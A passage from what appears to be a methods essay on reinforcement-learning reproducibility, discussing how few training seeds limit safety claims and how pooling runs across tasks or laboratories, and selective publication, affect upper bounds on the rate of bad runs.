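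Small experiments can also investigate why a method works. *Position* (2024) argues that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per task, and recommends instead testing specific explanations of an algorithm's behaviour. For example, removing the quadrotor's correcting program had such a large effect that a few runs are enough to show it. Narrower claims are the best answer to the objection, but they will help only if reviewers stop expecting every paper to present a generally safe method.

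The third option is to pool results across tasks. If a laboratory trains a method five times on each of eight tasks and all 40 runs are acceptable, the upper bound on the share of bad runs is 7.2% on average over the eight tasks, but still 45% for any one of them. Pooling therefore helps only a paper that makes a general claim across tasks.

Laboratories could also pool their runs on the same task. Twelve laboratories with five acceptable runs each would have 60, enough for a bound of 4.9%. But their runs may not be comparable. Gorsane and colleagues found that published results for the same algorithm on the same game map differed widely, even between papers that used the same version of the game and similar training times. A pooled bound would then describe a mixture of implementations, which may be closer to what a new user can expect than one laboratory's results.

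Selective publication is a bigger problem for pooling. Suppose 10% of a method's runs are bad and each group trains it five times. About 59% of groups will see no bad run. If only those groups publish, twelve of their papers will report 60 runs, none of them bad, and the pooled upper bound of 4.9% will be about half the true rate. Groups that want to pool their results should therefore register each run before they start it and report how it ended.
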